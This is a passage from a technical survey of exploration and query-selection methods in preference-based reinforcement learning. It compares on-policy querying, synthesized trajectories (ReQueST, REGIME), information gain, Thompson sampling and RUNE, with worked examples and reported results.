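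PPE first extends the agent's exploration into behaviour that is near the current policy but scarce in the labelled data. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) describes it as using a detector for trajectories unlike those the reward model was trained on. PPE then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in its queries, so that the reward model learns about the new region without losing accuracy in the old one. Zhu and colleagues report that PPE used both feedback and simulation more efficiently than the comparison methods on continuous control tasks. An earlier version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), emphasised accuracy near the policy, but also found that encouraging diverse feedback substantially improved efficiency.

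PPE refines the original position but also gives up part of it. It is still based on the idea that the reward model needs to be accurate near the policy, but it improves that accuracy by generating trajectories that ordinary training would not have produced. It keeps the original restriction that the agent shouldn't go far from the policy.

### When the policy settles too early

On-policy queries correct overrated behaviours more reliably than underrated ones. If the reward model overrates kicking, the policy kicks and raters object. If it underrates hopping, the policy stops hopping, so raters see no more hops and can't correct the low score. This is why the greedy agent in the worked example got stuck. Even an overrated behaviour can go uncorrected once the policy does nothing else, because raters who compare kicking only with kicking cannot report that hopping is better.

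Policies do settle early in practice. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) describes how agents in ordinary reinforcement learning lose their randomness too soon, settle on safe behaviour with a low reward, and forget rare successes before they can build on them. Those agents at least observe the reward when they succeed, whereas an RLHF agent may never learn that it succeeded, because a rater has to see the clip first.

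Driss and colleagues argue that this happens in RLHF and blame near-policy querying in particular. A policy that maximises the current reward model produces increasingly similar clips, so each answer adds less information. In their experiments with simulated raters, existing methods got stuck in inferior behaviour and needed too much feedback to recover. Giving each of several agents its own reward model from an ensemble didn't help much, because the models became so similar that the agents performed much like QPA. Driss and colleagues instead train one policy for predicted reward alone and give several others a bonus for being easy to tell apart, as long as their predicted returns stay close enough to the first policy's.

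Defenders of ordinary training can reply that real policies are not greedy. PEBBLE, QPA and DUO all use soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. When Hu and colleagues removed this bonus from QPA, performance suffered. They favour exploring the environment but found exploration in the choice of queries wasteful. Christiano and colleagues had taken similar precautions. In their robotics experiments, they adjusted the bonus for randomness because a changing reward could leave the policy exploring too little. On Atari, they trained the reward models before the policy so that the agent would be less likely to learn a bad policy irreversibly.

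Randomness can delay the point at which a policy stops producing lower-scoring behaviours, but the length of the delay depends on how strong the randomness is. Suppose an agent has two behaviours and the reward model scores one 1 point higher. A policy that trades reward against unpredictability chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to exp(predicted return / T), where the *temperature* T sets the weight on unpredictability. At T = 0.5, the policy chooses the lower-scoring behaviour 12% of the time, and about one random pair in five contains both behaviours, so raters will soon reveal whether the reward model ranks them wrongly. At T = 0.1, only about one pair in 11,000 contains both, so a budget of 1,000 random queries would probably never include a comparison of the two.

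This calculation also assumes that the agent can produce either behaviour in a single choice. A backflip takes a coordinated sequence of unusual actions, and noise that varies each action separately rarely produces one. If the flip required 20 unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one half, it would occur about once in a million attempts.

Raters can make up for some of this by rewarding progress. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on the true score have trouble learning to pass other cars, because random actions rarely succeed. Christiano and colleagues' human raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm. Hopper may have learned its backflip in a similar way, with raters preferring each slightly better attempt until a whole flip appeared, in which case nobody had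 to generate the flip deliberately. This is probably the best defence of ordinary training, but it requires every intermediate step to look better than the last. If a robot has to put down a half-finished job before it can try a better method, raters who see only the first part will prefer the clips in which it carries on.

For language models, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy also makes the policy settle more slowly. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Every response the reference policy could give remains possible, but some can become much rarer. If the reference policy gives a certain kind of response once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model scores it 5β below the rest, the trained model gives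 it about once in 1.5 million. The penalty preserves variety the reference policy already had but cannot add any. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) criticises simple online methods on similar grounds, because they explore only through the model's own randomness and cover too little of the space of possible responses.

Late in training, the remaining differences between clips may also be hard to judge. Driss and colleagues simulated raters who answer inconsistently when two clips have nearly equal returns, as people often do, and found that existing methods performed substantially worse. A settled policy produces many such pairs. Further answers about them mostly reflect the raters' inconsistency, and the buffer still lacks the behaviour that would expose the reward model's error.

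## The case for generating trajectories solely to learn the reward

If a settled policy no longer produces the clip that would correct its reward model, one remedy is to stop relying on that policy for clips and split RLHF into two stages. A program first generates the trajectories that are most informative about the reward, however bad the behavior looks. The agent starts to pursue reward only once the reward model is good enough.

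In the four-trajectory example, comparing the two bad trajectories, C and D, was the better choice whenever the return lost in producing them didn't count. Generating trajectories solely to learn the reward has other advantages. A reward model trained on a wide range of behaviour may still be accurate when the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar. Raters can also answer their questions in one sitting, without waiting for a policy to train in between.

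### Queries designed to rule out rewards

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the idea to a simulated car. They assume that the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of d features that the designer chooses by hand:

R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ)

The features φ might be the car's speed and its distance from other cars. The program can compute them for any trajectory, so only the weights w are unknown. A rater who never made mistakes would prefer trajectory A to trajectory B exactly when the weighted sum of A's features is greater than that of B's.

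Geometrically, each candidate set of weights is a point in space. Doubling all the weights would not change a perfectly consistent rater's choices, so the method considers only points within a distance of 1 from the origin. Each query corresponds to a plane through the origin, and the answer indicates which side the true weights are on. Because real raters make mistakes, the method keeps the points on the other side. As in the earlier Bayesian example, it multiplies each point's probability by the probability of the observed answer under that point's weights.

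The best query, on this approach, is the one that removes the most probability from the candidates, a criterion called *volume removal*. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write it as

maximise the smaller of E[1 − P(A preferred | w)] and E[1 − P(B preferred | w)]

where the expectations average over the current beliefs about w. Taking the smaller of the two guards against an unhelpful answer.

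The program constructs its pair of trajectories rather than picking one from a replay buffer. It adjusts the starting position, the other cars' movements and the controls for both trajectories to raise the score, subject to the simulator's physics. It can therefore create situations that ordinary driving would seldom produce, such as another car braking at exactly the moment when the best response differs under two candidate rewards.

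The method picks each query without planning ahead, but a known theorem limits how many extra queries this requires. If the method may ask ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume, so it needs at most about 4.6 times as many queries to remove 99% as much. In driving simulations by Sadigh and colleagues, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not synthesise them.

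However, synthesis is slow, and a person has to wait while the computer searches for the next pair. Bıyık and Sadigh shorten the wait by sampling 500,000 pairs in advance and choosing ten queries at a time, but this requires more queries in total.

### A query that scores highest and teaches nothing

The theorem assumes that the search always finds a highest-scoring query. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that one such query shows the rater the same trajectory twice, so the answer would reveal nothing about the reward.

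In such a query, the rater picks the first copy with probability 0.5 whatever the true weights are, so every candidate loses half its probability. No query with two answers can guarantee a larger loss. But since all the candidates lose the same share, their relative probabilities do not change and the agent learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the method had worked in practice only because the search tends to stop at a local optimum, where the query is often more informative than at the global optimum.

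Less extreme versions of the problem do occur. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be right. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because that question divides the range in half. But nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

A simplified example with linear rewards shows how information gain avoids this. Suppose each extra metre per second either adds 1 to the return or subtracts 1, with equal probability. A rater would pick the better speed only 55% of the time when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, but almost always when choosing between 2 and 8. In both queries, the agent expects the rater to pick either option with probability 0.5, so volume removal scores the queries equally. Information gain, which subtracts the rater's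 uncertainty, is 0.007 bits for the first query and 0.975 bits for the second. It is zero, its minimum, for identical trajectories.

Information gain therefore favours questions that are hard for the agent to predict but easy for the person to answer, without needing a separate term for ease. Bıyık and colleagues show that it takes about as much computation as volume removal and has a similar guarantee for choosing questions one at a time. They also derive a rule that assigns each question a penalty and stops the questioning when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

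They compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly chosen reward functions, and information gain learned the reward faster on all four. They then asked each participant 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each criterion. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real Fetch robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the results agree with the theory.

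Both criteria still need a designer to supply features that capture what people care about. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this requirement by replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent functions of many shapes. Camera images and neural network rewards need a different method.

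### ReQueST and imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present ReQueST, a method that learns a simulator, so the agent does not need to be given one. ReQueST then uses the simulator to generate trajectories for people to judge.

ReQueST first collects trajectories without human feedback, which in the experiments meant acting randomly, and trains a model of the environment on them. This model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and estimates how probable a whole trajectory is. ReQueST then synthesises trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model, an ensemble of four neural networks, learns to predict these labels. Synthesis and labelling repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. ReQueST deploys an agent only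 after this, and the agent plans its actions with the same environment model.

To synthesise a query, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is an acquisition function, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism matters. In every round the program generates one trajectory for each of four versions of J:

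- *High uncertainty* looks for behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees.
- *High predicted reward* looks for behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
- *Low predicted reward* looks for behaviour the model considers unsafe, so that a person can confirm it.
- *High novelty* looks for states far from any that already have labels, which helps early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is a poor guide.

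Generating trajectories with high predicted reward answers the main argument for on-policy queries, because it finds behaviour the reward model overrates before any agent acts on the error. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map. Its initial example trajectories were neutral on the way to the goal and good once inside, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards for travelling further in the same direction. The first reward-maximising queries went to the far corner, the simulated rater labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared.

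The flat map also contained a trap. The agent started in the opposite corner during training, but in the test it started close to the trap and had to go around it. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could request feedback only on real trajectories from the training environment. One followed the policy that maximised the current reward model, much like the system of Christiano and colleagues, and the other acted at random. Neither method learned that the trap was unsafe, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

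This result is less impressive than it looks, because the task was designed as a check on the idea. ReQueST was given the map's dynamics instead of having to learn them, and its queries could jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, including the trap. The baselines could query only places they reached. A second test, on handwritten digits, had a similar imbalance. The test used the digits 0 to 4, and the baselines could request labels only for 5 to 9, but ReQueST's image model had been trained on all ten digits.

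The car-racing video game was a fairer test, since training and testing used the same starting conditions and ReQueST learned its environment model from images. ReQueST again beat both baselines, mostly because their queries lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road. In this game, removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance more than removing any of the other three aims. On the digits and the map, removing the search for uncertainty hurt most. All the raters were simulated, and each result is an average of only three runs.

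### ReQueST with human data

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the method would work when all the data came from people. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

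Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, trying to stay safe, in place of an agent exploring at random. Their 15,000 trajectories trained the environment model. One contractor then watched 500 short clips that this model generated from random actions, and drew a curve over each to show how good every moment was. The program used the first reward model, trained on these curves, to synthesise 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward it could find and half with the lowest. A contractor labelled these too. The exploration took 160 person-hours, and the labelling only ten.

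| Agent in the arena with an edge | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer during training than the conventional agent |
| Conventional agent trained on the true reward | 3 | more than 900 before it learned to stay on |
| Random actions | 1 | in about half of the test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Retraining the whole system without the trajectories that contained falls made little difference to the agent's safety when deployed.

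In another version of the arena, the conventional agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST, whose reward came from a model of people's judgements, was the only method that could do the task.

The kind of label mattered a great deal. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so when Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the reward model had almost no examples of success and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves avoided this problem by rewarding progress towards an apple, even in clips where the agent never reached one. But an agent that followed the curves exactly would have walked up to an apple and stopped, so they also programmed in a bonus for eating it.

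These experiments show that people can judge imagined clips well enough to train a competent agent. They provide less evidence about the value of optimising the clips. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 labelled clips, in a test that used both random and optimised ones. ReQueST also shifts human effort from judging behaviour to exploring the environment, at a ratio of sixteen to one in this case. This shift makes sense if the same environment model can be used for many tasks, as Reddy and colleagues suggest it could.

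### Covering the features before asking anyone

ReQueST still alternates between generating trajectories and labelling them. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduces REGIME, an algorithm that chooses every trajectory before a rater answers any questions.

REGIME begins by exploring the environment without a reward until it can predict how states follow from actions. With these predictions, it estimates the average features φ(π) that any policy π would produce. It then picks pairs of policies whose features differ in ways that the earlier pairs did not cover. Each pair maximises the length of the difference x = φ(π₀) − φ(π₁), measured as

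√(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

where the matrix Σ records the differences covered so far. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each chosen pair adds xxᵀ to it, which shrinks the score of similar pairs later.

Suppose a driving agent has two features, speed and clearance, and Σ starts as the identity matrix. One pair of policies differs by 3 in speed only, and another differs by 2 in clearance only. Their squared scores are 9 and 4, so REGIME selects the speed pair first. That raises the entry for speed in Σ from 1 to 10 and lowers the pair's squared score to 0.9, so REGIME selects the clearance pair next. The clearance pair's squared score then falls to 0.8, and REGIME returns to the speed pair. It keeps alternating between the two pairs without using any answers.

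REGIME finally runs each pair of policies to obtain two trajectories and sends all the trajectory pairs to raters. It then fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for that reward.

The proof that this works needs several assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of d known features at each step, with limits on the size of the features, the weights and the total return. Raters must answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula. There must also be a reliable way to learn the environment's dynamics by exploring without a reward, which theorists have established for some classes of environment. For an environment with S states and A actions, the policy is then within ε of optimal, with high probability, after about

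- (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² pairs of trajectories, and
- κ²d² / ε² labels.

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the effects of the trajectory's length and the size limits. Only the first includes S and A, because the agent has to learn how a large environment works but does not need the raters' help to do so. Zhan and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which collects answers as it explores. That algorithm has the same bound on trajectory pairs, but every pair needs a label.

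The share of labels REGIME saves depends on κ, which measures how one-sided raters' answers can become. If p is the probability that a rater picks the better trajectory when the gap in return is as large as possible, κ is 1/(p(1 − p)). Consider an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 features, ignoring everything the expressions leave out. If the largest gap is 1, κ is about 5, and the bound on labels falls from roughly 403,000/ε² to 2,600/ε². If the largest gap is 5, κ is about 150, the term κ²d² dominates both bounds, and REGIME saves only about 15% of the labels. Since κ grows exponentially with the gap, REGIME would save only a tiny share of the labels on long tasks with large returns.

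To reduce κ, Zhan and colleagues propose asking raters to compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. κ then depends on the most that one action can change the return, rather than on the largest possible return. In many tasks the agent can recover from a single mistake, so this quantity is much smaller. But the rater then has to judge how each action would turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, which is harder than judging which of two clips looks better.

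### Pre-training without a reward

PEBBLE follows a looser version of the same order. Before it queries raters, its agent undergoes *unsupervised pre-training*, which rewards it for visiting as wide a range of states as possible. An untrained policy might only twitch, but after pre-training the first clips show a robot moving in many different ways, so raters have distinct behaviors to compare.

Zhan and colleagues cite PEBBLE as a practical case of their framework and see a similar separation in InstructGPT, where most of the comparisons did not depend on later training. But PEBBLE separates the jobs only during pre-training, after which its agent maximises the learned reward in the usual way. Its pre-training also encourages variety in states, as the novelty bonuses described earlier do, whereas REGIME encourages variety in the features that determine the reward.

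### Labels spent where no good policy goes

A method that learns the reward everywhere will use some of its labels on behaviour that no sensible policy would produce. Hu and colleagues made this complaint about query selection, and it applies more strongly to a method that seeks out such behaviour. REGIME has to estimate all d reward weights. If a driving reward has 30 features and only three of them distinguish the policies worth considering, the factor d² in the bound on labels is 900, though 9 might have been enough.

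The clearest evidence against generating trajectories solely to learn the reward comes from the ReQueST paper. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models under the same starting conditions as in training, on both the digit and map tasks, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. Real trajectories show what the agent will encounter, so labels for anything else are partly wasted. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) credits earlier work with a further criticism, that criteria based on uncertainty about the reward's parameters can be suboptimal. Some researchers therefore choose questions that help decide between policies.

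Defenders of separation can reply that nobody knows in advance which three features matter. A policy may look hopeless only because the agent has the wrong weight for one of the other 27, as B looked worse than A in the four-trajectory example. Comparing two crashes can also settle a question about safe driving, as comparing C with D did for B. This reply is stronger when the reward model generalises well. It works well for a weighted sum of sensible features, but a large neural network may learn to tell one crash from another without improving its other predictions. That may be why the complaint has more support in experiments with neural networks than in the theory.

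An agent that generates trajectories solely to learn the reward also doesn't have to cover all behaviour uniformly. ReQueST devotes a quarter of its queries to behaviour with high predicted reward, which a policy trained on that reward would be likely to produce. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2019) first uses human demonstrations of the task to give the agent a rough idea of the reward, which reduces the range of possibilities that its queries have to cover.

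The best reply is that the agent may not stay where it was trained. The trap on the map was irrelevant to a policy that started in the safe corner, but it mattered once the starting point moved. Zhan and colleagues also note that the trajectories REGIME collects can be used to learn many different rewards. Exploration therefore need not be repeated for each task, although raters would have to label the pairs again for each new reward. For one fixed task with few labels, the evidence favours collecting trajectories near the policy.

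### When the imagined environment is wrong

A learned model of the environment is most accurate where it has the most data. ReQueST searches for unusual, uncertain or dangerous trajectories, which the model's training data are least likely to include. Maximizing a score may also exploit the model's mistakes and produce an image that makes the reward ensemble's members disagree because it doesn't resemble anything real.

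The penalty λ log p(τ) is supposed to prevent this, but no single value of λ suits every task. On the map, ReQueST needed λ = 0, which allowed impossible jumps. In the racing game, allowing such jumps produced clips that people could not have understood, even with a strong penalty, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real state and make every later state follow from the environment model's predictions. This keeps the clip consistent with the model but doesn't correct the model's errors.

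A rater can label a clip correctly even if the clip is inaccurate. If it shows a car in a ditch, the rater is right to judge that as bad, even if the car could never have got there by the route shown. This is why the impossible jumps on the map did no harm. Errors in the dynamics mostly waste labels on situations that never arise, as long as the rater can recognise what is on the screen and judges the states rather than the route between them.

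Omissions are more serious, because no acquisition function can produce a query about an accident that the environment model cannot depict. In the arena, models trained only on safe trajectories still produced safe agents, which suggests that clips of an agent approaching the edge were enough. Rahtz and colleagues warn that some tasks have no such gradual approach to danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant its grip opens. They suggest collecting data on less harmful accidents, such as dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise.

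The agent also plans with the environment model after deployment, so errors in the model can lead to bad actions as well as bad queries. Reddy and colleagues propose updating the model with data from the agent's behaviour as it trains. This would make the model more accurate in the states the agent visits, but it would also make the queries depend partly on the current policy again, which generating trajectories solely to learn the reward was meant to avoid.

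## The case for one policy that seeks both reward and uncertainty

Splitting RLHF into two stages requires someone to decide when the reward model is good enough, and it uses labels on behaviour that no sensible policy would adopt. A single policy can avoid both problems if it follows trajectories that either look good or might turn out to be good. In the four-trajectory example, it would try B but not C or D. Exploration ends on its own once no alternative could plausibly beat the current best.

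### Optimism and Thompson sampling

An optimistic agent estimates the highest return each policy could plausibly have given the evidence, and follows the policy for which this is highest. In the example, it starts with B. If u is 2, it has found the better trajectory. If u is 0, the raters' answers lower B's highest plausible return until it is below A's return of 1, and the agent switches to A. As answers accumulate, every policy's highest plausible return approaches its estimated return, and the agent eventually maximises reward alone.

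Efroni, Merlis and Mannor work out the mathematics for an agent that receives one numerical score per trajectory in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020). Their optimistic algorithm picks the policy that maximises

estimated return + l √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

where d lists how often the policy can expect to take each action in each state, Σ records what earlier trajectories covered, and l sets how cautious the agent is about ruling out high rewards. The square root is the same measure of uncovered ground that REGIME uses to choose its pairs, but here the agent adds it to the return.

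This bonus is defined for the whole policy, but ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, and the square root of a sum does not split into separate terms for each step. Efroni and colleagues describe the maximisation as computationally hard. In RLHF, the bonus measures uncertainty about the difference between two policies. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) call the corresponding maximisation intractable too in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even for small environments where the agent could list every state.

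Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one reward function at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, and follows the best policy for that reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can find that policy, because the drawn reward is an ordinary reward function. In the example, the agent draws u = 2 with probability 0.4 and follows B, and otherwise follows A. If it produces a pair of clips from two independent draws, the pair contains both A and B 48% of the time. This falls below 10% once answers have raised the probability of u = 2 to 0.95, and to 2% at 0.99. The agent never produces C or D, because neither is the best trajectory under any reward it considers possible.

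Thompson sampling is more tractable than optimism but has a weaker guarantee. When the agent already knows how its environment behaves, the regret bound that Efroni and colleagues prove for Thompson sampling is √(SA) times their bound for optimism, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, the bound is 20 times larger, but both bounds are upper limits, so the real gap in regret may be much smaller.

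### Three ways to weigh reward against doubt

How much should an agent value a small chance of something excellent? Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, compared several answers on robots that learn from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Their reward model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a rating for each outcome along with a standard deviation. An outcome is a short list of features of a trajectory, such as the forces on a robot hand's fingertips. Write μ for the predicted rating, σ for its standard deviation and f* for the best rating so far. Three of their acquisition functions are:

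- *Probability of improvement*, the chance that the outcome beats f*. It equals Φ((μ − f* − ξ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ξ is a margin that the designer sets.
- *Expected improvement*, the average amount by which the outcome beats f*, counting any shortfall as zero.
- *Upper confidence bound*, μ plus a multiple of σ, which is optimism applied to a single outcome.

Suppose the best rating so far is 10, the margin is zero and the multiple is 2. The three criteria then disagree about which of these outcomes deserves a rating:

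| Outcome | μ | σ | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 11.5 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 17 |
| Z | 5 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 19 |

Probability of improvement selects X, which will almost certainly be slightly better than anything before it. Expected improvement selects Y, which probably won't improve on earlier results but could bring a larger gain than X. The upper confidence bound selects Z, which is probably much worse but could be the best of all.

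Daniel and colleagues tested the criteria on a simulated arm with five joints, using noisy ratings from a program. Probability of improvement, the greedy criterion, needed the fewest ratings and finished with the lowest reward, while the upper confidence bound asked for many more ratings. The differences in final reward were small, so the greedy criterion is attractive when a person has to supply the ratings. They used this criterion to teach a real robot hand to grasp a box filled with metal. Each trial had 150 attempts, and the robot needed six ratings in one trial and twelve in another. It needed 27 in a third because a thumb joint broke and it had to find a different grasp.

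The robot needs few ratings partly because of a stopping rule. It requests a rating only if its uncertainty exceeds the rater's estimated noise by a set factor. Raising that factor from 1.3 to 1.5 in simulation cut the number of ratings by about half and had a moderate effect on performance. With a factor of 5, the robot failed to learn the task.

These experiments bear on the dilemma only indirectly, because the criteria ranked outcomes that the robot had already produced. The robot did not know which movements would produce a requested outcome, so its policy maximised the predicted rating. Daniel and colleagues also tested a version in which probability of improvement chose the arm's control parameters directly. After 50 ratings, this version had not found a good solution and was significantly worse than their own method. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting ratings from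 many control parameters instead of a few features, so the result is not evidence against seeking uncertainty itself.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Thompson sampling lets an agent's uncertainty influence its behaviour. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei et al., 2019) adapts it to learn from comparisons. In each round, the agent samples two models from its beliefs, each specifying the transition dynamics and a reward for every state and action. It computes the best policy for each model and runs both, and a rater says which trajectory is better. The agent then updates its beliefs about the rewards and the dynamics.

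This procedure follows each policy with the probability that the agent assigns to its being the best. The two policies often differ while the agent's beliefs are vague, which makes comparing them informative, and they usually agree once its beliefs are sharp. The agent also can't give up on a behaviour too early. If it stopped trying an action, no new answers would narrow its beliefs about that action's reward, so it would eventually draw a value high enough to try the action again. A greedy policy that has wrongly dropped hopping has no such mechanism for returning to it.

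The regret guarantee rests on an accounting argument. Novoseller and colleagues divide the square of the expected regret in a round by the information that the round provides about which policy is best. If this ratio never exceeds some limit Γ, an expensive round must also be an instructive one. But there is only so much to learn. The identity of the best policy has a finite entropy H, so expensive rounds cannot continue indefinitely, and the regret over N rounds is at most √(ΓHN). For an environment with S states and A actions, they derive an expected regret that grows at the rate

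S √(2AT log A)

where T is the number of steps. Quadrupling the steps doubles the regret, so the average shortfall per step halves. They believe this was the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences.

The rate comes with substantial conditions. It is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee about the first thousand steps. It also assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with the gap in returns, unlike in the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the agent can keep a separate reward for every state and action.

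Dueling Posterior Sampling did well in simulations under the Bradley–Terry formula too. Across 100 runs in each of three environments, it clearly beat a method that explores by taking random actions, and it was competitive with a version of Thompson sampling that received the true rewards. One of the environments, RiverSwim, has six states and two actions. An agent quickly finds a small reward by always choosing one action, but must keep choosing the other to reach a much larger reward. On RiverSwim, Dueling Posterior Sampling generally did better with a slightly noisy rater than with an almost perfect one, since reliable answers made the small reward harder to abandon.

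Novoseller and colleagues designed the method for settings where running a trajectory takes as many resources as judging one, such as adaptive experiments or robots working with people. The case for a single policy is strongest there, because every trajectory has to both perform well and produce informative feedback.

### Adding experimental design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extend the idea to environments too large for a table of rewards. Like REGIME, their algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In each round, it estimates the weights from the rater's answers so far, then draws random weights around that estimate, with more spread in directions that earlier comparisons have not covered. It trains a policy on the reward defined by the drawn weights, and the rater compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

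When preference probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, total regret over T rounds is at most about √(κd³T), ignoring constants and logarithms. As before, κ measures how one-sided the raters' answers can become. A second version draws its weights around zero instead of around the estimate, so the policies it tries ignore everything learned about which direction is good. Those policies can be terrible, but the final policy is within ε of optimal after about κd³/ε² comparisons. The paper leaves open whether one version of Thompson sampling could guarantee both low regret and a good final policy.

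The second version's bound is smaller than REGIME's κ²d²/ε² labels when answers are one-sided. With 10 features and a largest gap in return of 1, it is roughly 5,100/ε², about twice REGIME's 2,600/ε². With a largest gap of 5, it is 150,000/ε², compared with 2.3 million/ε² for REGIME. The second version also avoids a maximisation step in REGIME that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe as intractable.

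Both versions require a person to answer a question after every round, which is impractical. A third algorithm therefore separates producing behaviour from choosing questions. It runs policies for newly drawn rewards, without asking anything, until labelling the collected pairs would increase its measure of information by a set factor. It then picks queries from the batch one at a time, always taking the pair that adds the most information, and stops when the chosen queries provide as much information as labelling every pair once. If the factor is 2, the regret bound rises by only about 40%, and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of T, so raters can answer many questions in one sitting.

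No algorithm can guarantee a large reduction in labels. In the worst case, keeping regret proportional to √T requires a number of queries proportional to T. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found that fewer queries can be enough outside the worst case. They tested their regret-minimising algorithms on Cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, with a program supplying the preferences. All the algorithms performed nearly as well as ordinary training on the true reward, and the one that selected its queries scored highest while using far fewer queries. But Cartpole is among the easiest control tasks, and the method has to run a round of reinforcement learning for every reward it samples, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

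### RUNE

RUNE, the method of Liang and colleagues, is a cheaper kind of optimism that works with neural networks. It trains one policy, on a reward that includes a bonus for doubt:

total reward = mean prediction + β_t × standard deviation of the predictions

RUNE computes the mean and the standard deviation over an ensemble of three reward models, which start from different random values and train on different batches of the same answers. The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every training step. Liang and colleagues tried three rates, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps. Whenever the reward models change, RUNE recalculates both parts of the reward for the entire replay buffer.

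The bonus fades as more answers bring the reward models into agreement, and also because β_t shrinks on a schedule whether or not they agree. If the models still disagree when β_t has become negligible, the agent stops seeking out the disagreement, whereas an agent using Thompson sampling would continue.

RUNE is easy to run because it computes a bonus at each step, but the sum of these bonuses can misstate how uncertain the return is. Suppose raters have seen two movements only together, and their answers imply that the pair is worth 2. The three reward models might split this value between the movements as 2 and 0, 0 and 2, and 1 and 1. They would then predict the same return for any trajectory that contains both movements, but their predictions for each movement would have a standard deviation of 0.8. RUNE would therefore reward the agent for repeating a combination whose value is already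 known.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They also added it to PrefPPO, which learns only from fresh trajectories, on a button-pressing task. An error-free program acted as the rater. The table gives the mean final success rate over five runs and the standard deviation.

| Task | Queries | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
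| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
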